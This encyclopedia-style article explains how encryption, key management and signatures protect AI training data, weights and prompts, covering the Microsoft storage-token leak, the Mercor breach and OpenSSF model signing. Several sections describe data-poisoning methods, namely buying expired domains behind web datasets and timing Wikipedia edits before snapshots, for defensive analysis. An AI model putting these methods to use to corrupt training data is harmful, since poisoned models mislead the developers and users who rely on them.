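# Cryptographic protection of AI assets: encryption, signatures and keys for training data, model weights and prompts

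## How encryption, signatures and keys protect an AI system's files

Cryptographic protection of AI assets is the use of encryption, digital signatures and managed keys to keep an AI system's files and messages secret and to make any change to them detectable. Most of these methods already protect bank transfers and web pages. AI files are unusual, though, because a single model can fill a hundred gigabytes or more and may have been very expensive to produce, and a processor has to read it every time the system answers a question.

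### The assets and the people who might attack them

Training data is the text, images and other records from which a model learns. Weights are the numbers produced by that learning, and they make up the finished model. In 2024, according to The Decoder, OpenAI described them as sequences of numbers in one or more files, worth protecting because they embody the algorithms, data and computing power used to make them. Users send prompts to the running model and get answers back. A model also ships with smaller files, such as its settings and its tokenizer (the table used to split text into the pieces a model reads). Any file that goes into a model or ships with it is called an artifact.

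Secrecy and integrity matter to different degrees for each asset. Secrecy comes first for a company's unpublished weights, because a thief who copies them has a working model. For weights that anyone may download, the main concern is tampering. Training data raises both problems. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and partner agencies in four countries, points out that an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic of the system that learns from it. The guidance recommends protecting data at rest, in transit and during processing.

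| Asset | Stored | Moving | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Datasets and backups in cloud storage | Downloads from the web, copies to a training cluster | Batches in chip memory during training |
| Weights | Saved versions and release files | Copies on their way to a server, a customer or a phone | The loaded model in the memory of the chips that run it |
| Prompts and answers | Chat histories, logs, caches | Traffic between user and server | Text in server memory while the model works on it |

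The most obvious attacker is an outsider who breaks into storage or listens on a network, but an insider with a legitimate login could also be one. A cloud operator owns the machine and, according to *Security Model*, a page from the Canadian model developer Cohere, can read anything in the memory of a conventional host. A site that distributes models or datasets could swap a file, or someone who compromises the site could do so. If a developer installs its model in a customer's own data centre, it has to protect the weights from the customer, who has physical control of them.

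Who counts as an attacker depends on whose asset is being protected. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes three parties involved whenever a model answers a prompt. The model owner wants to hide the weights from the other two. The data owner wants to hide prompts and answers from the model owner and the service provider. The service provider, which supplies the machines, wants to assure the other two that it cannot see the weights, prompts or answers.

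### Encryption hides a file

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into data that looks random (ciphertext). Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual algorithm is AES, a US federal standard that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. The NSA guidance calls AES with 256-bit keys the de facto industry standard. AES is fast enough for very large files, but the sender and recipient need the same key, so someone has to deliver it safely.

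Public-key encryption avoids the delivery problem by using a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key and encrypt data with it, but only the matching private key can decrypt that data. Public-key encryption is far too slow for bulk data, so systems use it to send or agree on a symmetric key, then encrypt the data itself with AES.

Encryption does not prove where a file came from. For example, a forger can encrypt a poisoned dataset with a company's public key, and it will decrypt just as a genuine one would.

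Encryption by itself does not prevent changes. AES often runs in counter mode, in which the sender encrypts a running counter under the key to produce a stream of random-looking bits, then combines that stream with the plaintext by XOR (bit-by-bit addition without carrying). If an attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit flips in the decrypted plaintext. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such ciphertext "malleable". Every model weight has a sign bit, usually at a predictable place in the file, so an attacker who cannot read the weights could still flip the signs of chosen ones.

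Authenticated encryption solves that problem. Dworkin specifies the most common form, AES-GCM, which adds a tag of up to 16 bytes to each message. The tag depends on the key, the whole ciphertext and any additional authenticated data, which is information, such as a header, that the sender leaves readable but does not want altered. The recipient recomputes the tag, and if the two tags don't match, decryption returns an error instead of plaintext. A correct tag is strong evidence that someone with the key made the message, but it does not identify who. If fifty servers share a key, any of them could have written the file.

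### Hashes and signatures show that a file is the right one

A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes, that anyone can compute from a file without a key. If one bit of the file changes, so does the hash. A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier, but not who hashed it. Publishing a model's hash next to its download link helps users detect a corrupted download, but it gives little protection against an intruder on the site, who would replace both the file and the hash. A model usually consists of many files, so developers make a manifest that lists each file with its hash.

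A digital signature ties a file's hash to a person or organisation. The signer computes a value from the hash and a private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original version of a dataset and having each later revision signed by the person who made it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't hide the file's contents or show that they are of good quality. A developer can unknowingly sign poisoned data, and a thief who has the private key can sign any file.

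Official advice sometimes blurs the distinction between what encryption and signatures do. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), earlier joint guidance led by the NSA, recommends cryptographic methods, signatures and checksums to confirm each artifact's origin and integrity, but its example is encrypting safetensors files, a common format for weights. Encryption protects integrity only if it is authenticated. Even then, it confirms origin only to the people who share the key, so a public release needs a signature.

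Whoever checks a signature also needs the right public key. A certificate is a signed statement, usually from an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named party such as a web domain. Anyone who relies on the certificate has to trust the authority that issued it. If the authority makes a mistake, the incorrect certificate still passes every check. Even a correct certificate doesn't guarantee that the party it names is honest.

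TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, combines these parts. When a user opens a chat service, the server presents its certificate. The two sides agree on fresh symmetric keys through a public-key exchange, and the server signs the exchange to show that it holds the certified private key. Authenticated encryption protects everything sent after that. An eavesdropper cannot read the prompt or alter it unnoticed, but can still see the size and timing of the traffic. The protection ends where the TLS connection ends, which may be a gateway some distance from the machine that runs the model. Beyond that point, whoever runs the server can read the prompt in plaintext unless another measure hides it.

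All this assumes that the algorithms hold, which a warning in December 2026 put in doubt for some public-key methods.

### Encrypting a 140 GB model

Suppose a developer has a model of 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. The weights take up 140 GB, and the developer wants to keep them in cloud storage without trusting the storage.

AES-GCM cannot encrypt the model file as a single message. Dworkin limits a message to 2^39 − 256 bits, which is 2^36 − 32 bytes, or about 64 GiB (68.7 GB). Each 16-byte block needs its own value of a 32-bit counter, and GCM can use only 2^32 − 2 of those values for data. The file therefore has to be split into at least three messages.

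In practice the pieces are much smaller. A program should not use any plaintext until it has verified the tag, so with 64 GiB messages a server would have to hold almost half the model in memory before it could use the first weight. The encryption library of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, cuts data into frames of 4 KB by default, which would mean about 34 million frames for this model. Chunks of 64 MiB would give a more manageable 2,087. Short messages are also harder to forge. Dworkin estimates that the chance of a successful forgery is roughly the number of blocks divided by 2^t, where t is the tag length in bits. With a 16-byte tag, that is about 1 in 2^106 for a 64 MiB chunk and 1 in 2^96 for a message of the maximum length. Both chances are negligible, but the difference becomes serious with the shorter tags that the standard also permits.

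Each chunk needs its own nonce, a number that must be used only once with a given key. GCM starts its counter from the nonce, so two chunks with the same key and nonce are encrypted with the same stream of random-looking bits. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels out the stream and leaves the XOR of the two plaintexts. If a developer encrypted a public model and a secret fine-tuned version of it with the same key and nonces, anyone with both ciphertexts and the public weights could calculate the secret weights. A repeated nonce is also likely to reveal the internal value GCM uses to compute its tags, which would let an attacker forge chunks at will. Dworkin considers keeping nonces unique almost as important as keeping the key secret.

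One way to get unique nonces is to draw them at random. Random nonces eventually repeat, so the standard then allows at most 2^32 messages per key. Some large users find that too few, and in its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), NIST asked whether it should endorse variants that allow more. The other way is to count, so that chunk 0 gets nonce 0, chunk 1 gets nonce 1 and so on. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026), draft guidance for internet protocols, strongly encourages a counter or something like it. But if the developer retrains the model and encrypts the new version under the old key, starting again from zero, every nonce repeats. Using a new key for each version of the file prevents this.

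The chunks must also be bound to their order. Each tag covers only its own chunk, so if the file stores each nonce next to its chunk, an attacker can swap two chunks along with their nonces and tags, and both tags will still be correct. The model would load with some of its layers scrambled. The attacker could also cut off the end of the file. Dworkin's remedy is to put identifying information, such as a sequence number, into the additional authenticated data so that the reader can detect replayed, reordered or missing messages. For a model file, that means the model's name and version, the chunk's position and the total number of chunks. The total is needed because the reader cannot tell from position numbers alone whether chunks are missing from the end.

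### Encrypting the key

The developer now has a 32-byte secret to guard in place of a 140 GB one. The standard solution is envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts another. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* calls them the data encryption key and the key encryption key; shorter names are data key and wrapping key. For the example model it goes like this:

1. The developer's machine generates a random data key and encrypts the 2,087 chunks with it.
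2. The machine sends the data key over TLS to a key management service, which encrypts ("wraps") it with the wrapping key and returns the result.
3. The machine stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted chunks and erases the readable copy.

To load the model, a server fetches the file, sends the wrapped data key to the service for unwrapping, and decrypts the chunks. The wrapping key never leaves the service. The weights are not sent to the service and would exceed its size limit per request, which is 64 KiB at Google and 4 KB at AWS.

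A key management service holds wrapping keys, checks each request against a list of who may use which key, and logs every use. The developer can then audit access or cut it off from one place, which Google Cloud counts among the main advantages. The weak point is the login, because anyone with stolen credentials for an authorised account can get the data key as easily as the account's owner.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally without revealing them. Key services often keep their wrapping keys in HSMs, and *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends an HSM for the keys that encrypt weights, outputs and logs. An intruder who takes over a server connected to an HSM may be able to use the device to unwrap data keys during the intrusion, but cannot copy the wrapping key and use it afterwards.

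Envelope encryption makes it easier to replace the wrapping key. The service unwraps the data key with the old wrapping key and wraps it again with the new one. With AES-GCM, a wrapped key is about 60 bytes long (32 for the key, 12 for a nonce and 16 for a tag), so the developer rewrites only those bytes and leaves the 140 GB of encrypted data unchanged. AWS's *About data encryption* lists this among the method's benefits. To replace the data key, the developer has to decrypt and re-encrypt every chunk in every copy encrypted under that key.

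Rewrapping the data key does not help if a thief has both the old wrapping key and a copy of the old wrapped data key, because he can still recover the data key and decrypt the file. The developer then has to re-encrypt all 140 GB with a new data key. Even that protects only copies the thief has not yet taken, since he can still decrypt any ciphertext he has already downloaded.

### What happens when the model runs

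The protections described so far cover files in storage and in transit. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls from the US research organisation RAND, likewise applies its cryptographic controls for a deployed model's weights to their generation, storage and transmission. A model needs other protections while it is running.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code and its data from the rest of the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe its memory as inaccessible even to the operating system, with debugging tools switched off. Code running inside the environment can still read the weights in plaintext. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* documentation lists risks that remain in the company's own design, including flaws in the code inside the environment, an application that logs users' prompts, side channels (leaks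 through signals such as timing) and physical attack.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which hardware and software are running. The machine hashes its software as it starts up, then signs the hashes with a key that the hardware protects. A key service can require this statement before it unwraps a data key. Like any signature, attestation identifies the code but does not show whether the code is good.

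Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it and return an encrypted result that only the user can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI models in June 2025, and although it has become much faster since, it is still far from ordinary use. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards. On eight of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips, the system took 25.3 seconds to read a prompt of 130 tokens (words or pieces of words), before producing any answer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time to write an answer to just under 100 seconds per token, so a 300-token reply would take about eight hours. Its method also hides only the user's data, because the server holds the model's weights in plaintext.

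Ordinary hardware has to decrypt weights before it can compute with them. On a conventional server, the key service sends the data key, the server decrypts the 140 GB of weights, and they stay readable in memory for as long as the model is running.

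## Training data: Microsoft's storage leak and web datasets that change

Training data is usually spread more widely than finished weights, which a company can keep on a few machines. Researchers share it, contractors write it, and much of it comes from websites the developer doesn't control. In 2023, a Microsoft research team was found to have exposed private files through a download link, and another research team showed that strangers could cheaply buy control of part of several well-known public datasets.

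### The link that opened 38 TB

Microsoft's AI research division ran a public code repository, robust-models-transfer, with open-source code and models for image recognition. Visitors downloaded the models through a link to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that its staff had found the link opened the whole storage account, including 38 TB of private data. The files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the secrets included private SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and keys to Azure storage accounts.

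Microsoft (2023) described the exposure more narrowly, stating that the backups came from two former employees, that no customer data was exposed and that the leak put no other internal services at risk. Its statement does not mention the passwords and keys in the backups.

The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string in a web address that grants access to Azure storage. Whoever creates a token chooses what it opens (one file, a container of files or the whole account), what the holder may do there and when access ends. Software then uses the account key, the storage account's master secret, to compute a keyed hash of those terms. When someone opens the link, Azure recomputes the hash with its own copy of the key, and a match shows that nobody has altered the terms. Azure calls the hash a signature, but it isn't a digital signature in the usual sense, because the same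 secret key creates and checks it. The token doesn't identify its user, so anyone with the link can get in.

The token in Microsoft's repository gave full control of the entire storage account, so a visitor could have deleted or overwritten files as well as read them. Wiz pointed out that the published models were in a format based on Python's pickle, which can run code when a program loads a file. An attacker could have put malicious code into the models that Microsoft was recommending people download. Neither company reported any sign that someone had done this.

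The link first appeared in the repository on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended the expiry date to 6 October 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later, almost three years after it was first published.

Microsoft could not have found the token in a list in Azure, because Azure neither stores account-level tokens like this one nor records their creation. The user's browser downloads the account key and uses it to sign the token, and the storage account still looks private to an administrator. Usage logs can reveal a token, but only if someone has turned on logging for that account and only once somebody uses the token. Microsoft's routine scan of its public repositories did flag the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive.

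Revoking a token of this type is clumsy too. The owner has to replace the account key, which disables every other token made with that key. (Theft of the account key would be worse, since the thief could make new tokens at will; a stolen signing key caused a separate Microsoft breach in 2023.)

Microsoft maintained that the SAS feature had no vulnerability, while Wiz considered account-level tokens unsafe for sharing files outside a company. Microsoft is right that Azure enforced the token's terms as written, but Azure also allowed a 30-year token and kept no record of it, which makes a small mistake very hard to notice. Wiz also cited a Microsoft report that intruders create such tokens to keep their access to accounts they have broken into. Trend Micro, another security company, found other Microsoft tokens with overly broad rights (read, write, delete and list) in PC Manager, a Microsoft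 product unrelated to AI.

Microsoft recommends that tokens last an hour or less. That suits a program that can request new links, but not a link on a public page that people may follow for years. Wiz suggested tying a token to a server-side policy that an administrator can cancel without replacing the account key. It also recommended a separate storage account for files shared with outsiders. This would have prevented most of the damage here, because even a badly configured link would have exposed only files meant for the public.

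### Which kinds of storage encryption would have helped

Azure encrypts everything in its storage by default, but that did not help because the service decrypts files for any request it accepts, and the token made the request valid. Whether encryption protects against a leaked link depends on who has to supply the key.

Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen or discarded drive. Once the machine is running and the drive is unlocked, any program with permission to open a file can read it as plaintext. The NSA guidance recommends storage devices whose encryption modules meet a US federal standard, FIPS 140-3. It also recommends securely deleting a drive's data before reusing or retiring the drive, for example by destroying the key so that nobody can read the remaining ciphertext.

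With server-side encryption, the storage service encrypts files when they are uploaded and decrypts them when they are read. The provider can hold the wrapping key, or the customer can keep it in a key management service, but the storage service can use it until the customer disables it. On Azure, the storage account has permission to use the customer's key, so a valid SAS token still works. Amazon's storage service also checks whether the requester may use the key, which stops anonymous readers. But a pre-signed link carries the permissions of the person who created it, so anyone with the link can read the file if that person could.

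Some services let the customer send the key with each request instead. A leaked link is then useless without the key, but the provider still briefly handles both the key and the plaintext. With client-side encryption, as in the 140 GB example, the provider only ever has ciphertext.

| Type of encryption | Who can read the data | Does a leaked link expose it? | Cost to a training job |
|---|---|---|---|
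| Disk | Anyone with access to the files on the running machine | Yes | Very little |
| Server-side, provider's key | The provider and anyone whose request it accepts | Yes | None on the training machines |
| Server-side, customer's key in a key service | The same people, until the customer disables the key | Usually | Extra calls to the key service |
| Server-side, key sent with each request | People with the key and file access, and the provider during the request | No, without the key | Every training machine needs the key |
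| Client-side | People with the key and file access | No, without the key | Training machines need the key and do the decryption |

Decryption itself takes little computing power. AES-GCM typically runs at a few gigabytes a second on one core of a recent server processor, as measured by the speed test in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A training job that reads text needs much less. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, stored at 4 bytes each, over 60 days. The whole cluster reads 60 TB, or about 11.6 MB a second, and decrypting it would occupy less than 1% of one core. Images need more, but even 10,000 images a second at 100 KB each come to 1 GB a second, which a single core can still decrypt.

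File layout matters more than the speed of AES. Training sets usually come in shards, large files that each hold many examples. If a developer stores a billion images as separate files, each with its own data key, one pass through the dataset could require a billion calls to the key service. Packing 10,000 images into each shard reduces that to 100,000. But if the job reads examples from the shards in random order, it has to fetch and verify a whole authenticated chunk to get one image. With 64 MiB chunks and 100 KB images, it would read about 670 times as much data as it needed. To avoid this, the developer can use smaller chunks, or read each shard from start to finish and shuffle the examples in memory.

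Client-side encryption also prevents the provider's tools from searching or previewing the data. Customers have to compress data before encrypting it, because ciphertext looks random and doesn't compress. If the customer loses the key, the data can't be recovered.

Encrypting Microsoft's private backups would have been worthwhile despite those drawbacks. A visitor with the token would have downloaded only ciphertext, as long as the decryption key was not in the same account. That was a real risk, because the exposed backups were full of keys. The visitor could still have deleted or replaced files, and authenticated encryption would have revealed the replacements but not prevented them. The public models needed read-only access and a signature, not encryption.

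### Leaks from companies that supply training data

Scale AI, which prepares training data for other developers, made much the same mistake with Google Docs. Business Insider reviewed 85 of the company's documents in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. They contained thousands of pages of training data, instructions and project material for clients including Google, Meta and xAI. Anyone with the link could open them, and some were editable.

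Veritone, a US government contractor, had two exposed databases on Microsoft's government cloud. Researchers at the security company UpGuard found about 1.6 billion accessible documents in them, including AI training data, according to Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024).

The best-documented case from 2026 is the breach at Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Attackers had used a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen login to publish two versions of the library containing code that collected credentials from the machines it reached. TechRepublic's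 *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that these versions were available for roughly 40 minutes.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to 4 TB of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. Mercor did not confirm the amount, and reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets remained unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked. Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They alleged that the breach had exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots, which Mercor strongly disputed. In July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost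 Meta as a customer because of the breach but was in talks to double its valuation.

It is not clear how Lapsus$ got the data. If the group used credentials collected by the malicious code, server-side encryption would have been as useless as it was at Microsoft.

### Buying part of a public dataset

A public dataset doesn't need to be kept secret, but its users still need to know that they are getting the right data. Many large image datasets contain a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, rather than the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would take up several hundred terabytes. Publishing a list saves storage and avoids some privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the publisher looked at them.

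A website can change in that time. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used this gap for an attack they called split-view poisoning. Poisoning means planting training examples that make a model misbehave, and "split view" means that the publisher and the user see different content at the same address.

The simplest way to carry out the attack is to buy expired domains. A website's owner leases its domain, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can register it and put new images at the old addresses. The team looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, once in May and once in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. To find out what $1,000 would buy, they ranked the domains by images per dollar.

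| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
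| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives a somewhat higher range for $1,000, from 0.02% to 0.79%. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the first domains had expired by then.

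The team replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M on their own machines, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. In one test, they got the model to put a particular picture in the wrong category 60% of the time. In another, they got the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to flag a particular picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. An attacker can't edit the captions in the list, so the team chose images that already had suitable captions, on domains costing $1,000 in total. They tested only one fairly small image model, so the results don't show how much poisoned data a current chatbot would need.

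The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and answered every image request with a "not found" error. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already tried the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, where they had the original images, one domain looked like an attack, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no sign of the attack in LAION-400M.

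### Publishing hashes, and what it costs

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers add a SHA-256 hash of each image to the list. The user's download program hashes each file it receives and discards any that don't match. An attacker who buys a domain could then remove images from the dataset but not replace them, because it isn't feasible to make a different image with the same SHA-256 hash.

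But websites resize images, crop them or save them in new formats for ordinary reasons, and each of these changes alters the hash. The team compared the 3.3 million images in a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with what was online in 2023. About 2.9 million still loaded, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict hash check would therefore have rejected about 62% of the images that were still available, presumably almost all of them harmless.

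Unlike cryptographic hashes, perceptual hashes are designed to stay the same after small visual changes, and COYO-700M came with them. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until it has the expected perceptual hash, so these hashes don't offer real protection.

Documents change too. *RefinedGAW*, a collection of German academic web pages and PDFs, depends on live web addresses. When its creators tried to download a sample again in August 2026, 56% of the PDFs they could still get were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, but these made up only 23% of all the PDF records (*RefinedGAW*, 2026). They recovered exactly the same text for just 8% of the PDF records, so many identical files must have produced different text the second time. A publisher who wants users to be able to check a document should therefore hash the original file, because a hash of the extracted text can fail to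 match even when the document hasn't changed.

Hashes help only if software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues studied them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one included a check. LAION had published hashes of the image addresses and captions, but these would not reveal a swapped image.

After the team contacted them, the publishers released hashes of the image contents for six of the ten datasets (the four LAION sets and both Conceptual sets). The team also added an option for checking hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But when the team updated the paper, three datasets that had appeared since its first version (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no such hashes.

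Some projects check only that a download is a complete image. Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident photographs, still consists of links. *Theia* (2026) built a downloader for it that rejects partial files and error pages returned in place of images. The downloader would still accept a complete image substituted by a domain's new owner.

A web server's success code is even weaker evidence. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examined web pages cited as sources in answers to questions, where links have the same weakness as in datasets. Based on the server's codes alone, 11.8% of the addresses were dead. The figure rose to 16.0% when the study also counted pages that loaded but contained an error message, substitute content or a parked domain.

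The more reliable solution is for the publisher to keep copies. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archives its images so that everyone trains on the same ones, which is legally easier because the images are in the public domain. This also spares the original hosts, often public institutions, the cost of repeated downloads. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset for detecting dog droppings, also distributes its files through networks that use a file's hash as its address. A changed file gets a new address, so a researcher can confirm that a local copy is the one used in a given paper.

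Even then, the publisher should sign the whole list, because an intruder could replace the hashes in it. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) described extending a model-signing format to cover datasets. Carlini and colleagues also suggested a transparency log, which would help users notice if a publisher's server gave different lists to different people.

### Poison that passes every check

A hash doesn't protect against data that was already bad when the publisher hashed it. Carlini and colleagues showed that this can happen with Wikipedia, whose full snapshots are a common source of training text. Moderators often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently.

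An attacker can predict the right moment quite well. Wikipedia's software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an article's place in the previous snapshot shows roughly when its turn will come in the next one:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (article's time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

These predictions were usually accurate to within about 30 minutes. After comparing them with 18 months of edits and reversals, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits and expected account bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. In the other languages they studied, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

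Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators of English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release. The team estimated that this would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

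The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners adopts most of these proposals. It recommends that publishers attach hashes to the raw data and periodically download it again to check for changes, and that users discard anything that fails the hash check. Users of Conceptual Captions 3M would therefore have to accept the 62% loss. The guidance works better for a developer's own edits. It recommends adding a resized or cropped image to a signed, append-only database as a new entry and documenting the change. The developer should then verify the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails.

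The same guidance is only partly relevant to the Microsoft leak. It recommends AES-256 for stored data, which would not have prevented the leak if the storage service held the key. Its advice to classify data by sensitivity and restrict access is more relevant, since the researchers had put private backups in an account they shared with the public.

Later advice is more explicit about what cryptography can't do. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) concluded that access controls and encryption would not adequately deal with poisoned training data, which calls for filtering. In March 2026, Australia's cyber security agency updated its supply-chain guidance together with the NSA and agencies in six other countries. The guidance supplements the 2025 document and refers readers to it for data security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial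 intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists a new section on quarantining and testing data. The full text, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) also published, warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and don't reveal changes made before publication. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* also states that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it names no incident.

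The 2026 guidance advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated machines and scan it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks before moving it to internal systems. The 2025 document expresses less confidence in such scans, calling filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" for which the issuing agencies could not yet prescribe precise methods. It advises organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now.

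## Signing model weights: the OpenSSF standard

Published weights are well suited to digital signatures because, unlike the images behind a web dataset, they shouldn't change. A developer who wants to improve a model releases a new version, so any altered byte in the old one needs an explanation.

The people who run a model are rarely the ones who trained it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) says that open models reach users through hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, where nothing shows whether an uploaded file is the one the trainers intended to release. The files may then pass through a mirror or a company's internal storage before reaching the server that loads them.

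Users can't find tampering by inspecting the weights. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group behind the signing standard, said in OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the future* (2026) that a model's malicious behavior appears only when someone runs it. He said several accounts on Hugging Face have offered copies of Meta's Llama models, and some belonged to security researchers who wanted to show that a familiar name doesn't prove where a model came from. Insiders are a risk too. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

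### From a tool to a specification

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed its signing tool with Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer. Version 1.0 came out on 4 April 2025 as a command-line program and a Python library. The team tried several formats for the signed data during development but kept only one in the release. Some early adopters were already using another, which caused compatibility problems.

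The group published the format as a separate specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), on 25 June 2025. Developers can now write compatible tools in other programming languages, which matters to companies that don't want to run Python on their servers. Version 1.1 of the tool, released in October 2025, added support for keys in hardware devices. Sigstore's package page for the 10 October release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still classed the software as "alpha", although NVIDIA had been signing its public models for seven months. In July 2026 Maruseac said version 1.2 would come soon.

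He also described plans for version 2. An OMS signature file can currently hold only one type of claim, so signed statements about a model's test scores, or about which model it was derived from, each need their own file. A model with a long history could end up with tens of files. Version 2 would put all the claims in one file. The first proposal was to write one signature per line, but that would let someone delete an unwelcome line. In July the group was still discussing the format.

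### How signing and checking work

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the format layer by layer. To sign a model, the tool does the following:

1. It hashes every file in the model's folder, for example with SHA-256.
2. It builds a manifest that lists each file's path and hash.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement in the in-toto format, which software developers already use for claims about how a program was made, and signs the statement.
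4. It packs the statement and signature together with whatever a verifier needs to check them, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a separate file, by default `model.sig`.

Signing doesn't change the model's files, so software that doesn't support signatures can still load them. To verify the model, the tool first checks the signature on the statement. Then it hashes the files again and compares the new manifest with the signed one.

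A toy model with three files shows what this catches. Each file contains a single character, with no line break, so anyone can check the hashes. An attacker changes the "1" in the weights file to a "0", which alters only one bit.

| File | Content when signed | SHA-256 hash begins | Hash after the attack begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weights.bin` | 1 | 6b86b273 | 5feceb66 |
| `config.json` | 2 | d4735e3a | d4735e3a |
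| `tokenizer.json` | a | ca978112 | ca978112 |

The signature is still valid, because the attacker hasn't touched the signed manifest. Verification fails when the hashes are compared, because the first one doesn't match. If the attacker also writes the new hash into the manifest, the signature becomes invalid. The attacker's remaining option is to sign the new manifest with a different key. Every hash and the signature will then be correct, and only the signer's name will be wrong.

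Signing one manifest also protects against mixing files from different versions. Red Hat points out that if each file were signed separately, someone could combine new weights with an old tokenizer. Each signature would be valid, but the model might not work as its developer intended. A signed manifest prevents this because verification checks the files as a set. When Red Hat signed a small IBM model, Granite 3.2 2B, and then deleted its settings file, verification failed.

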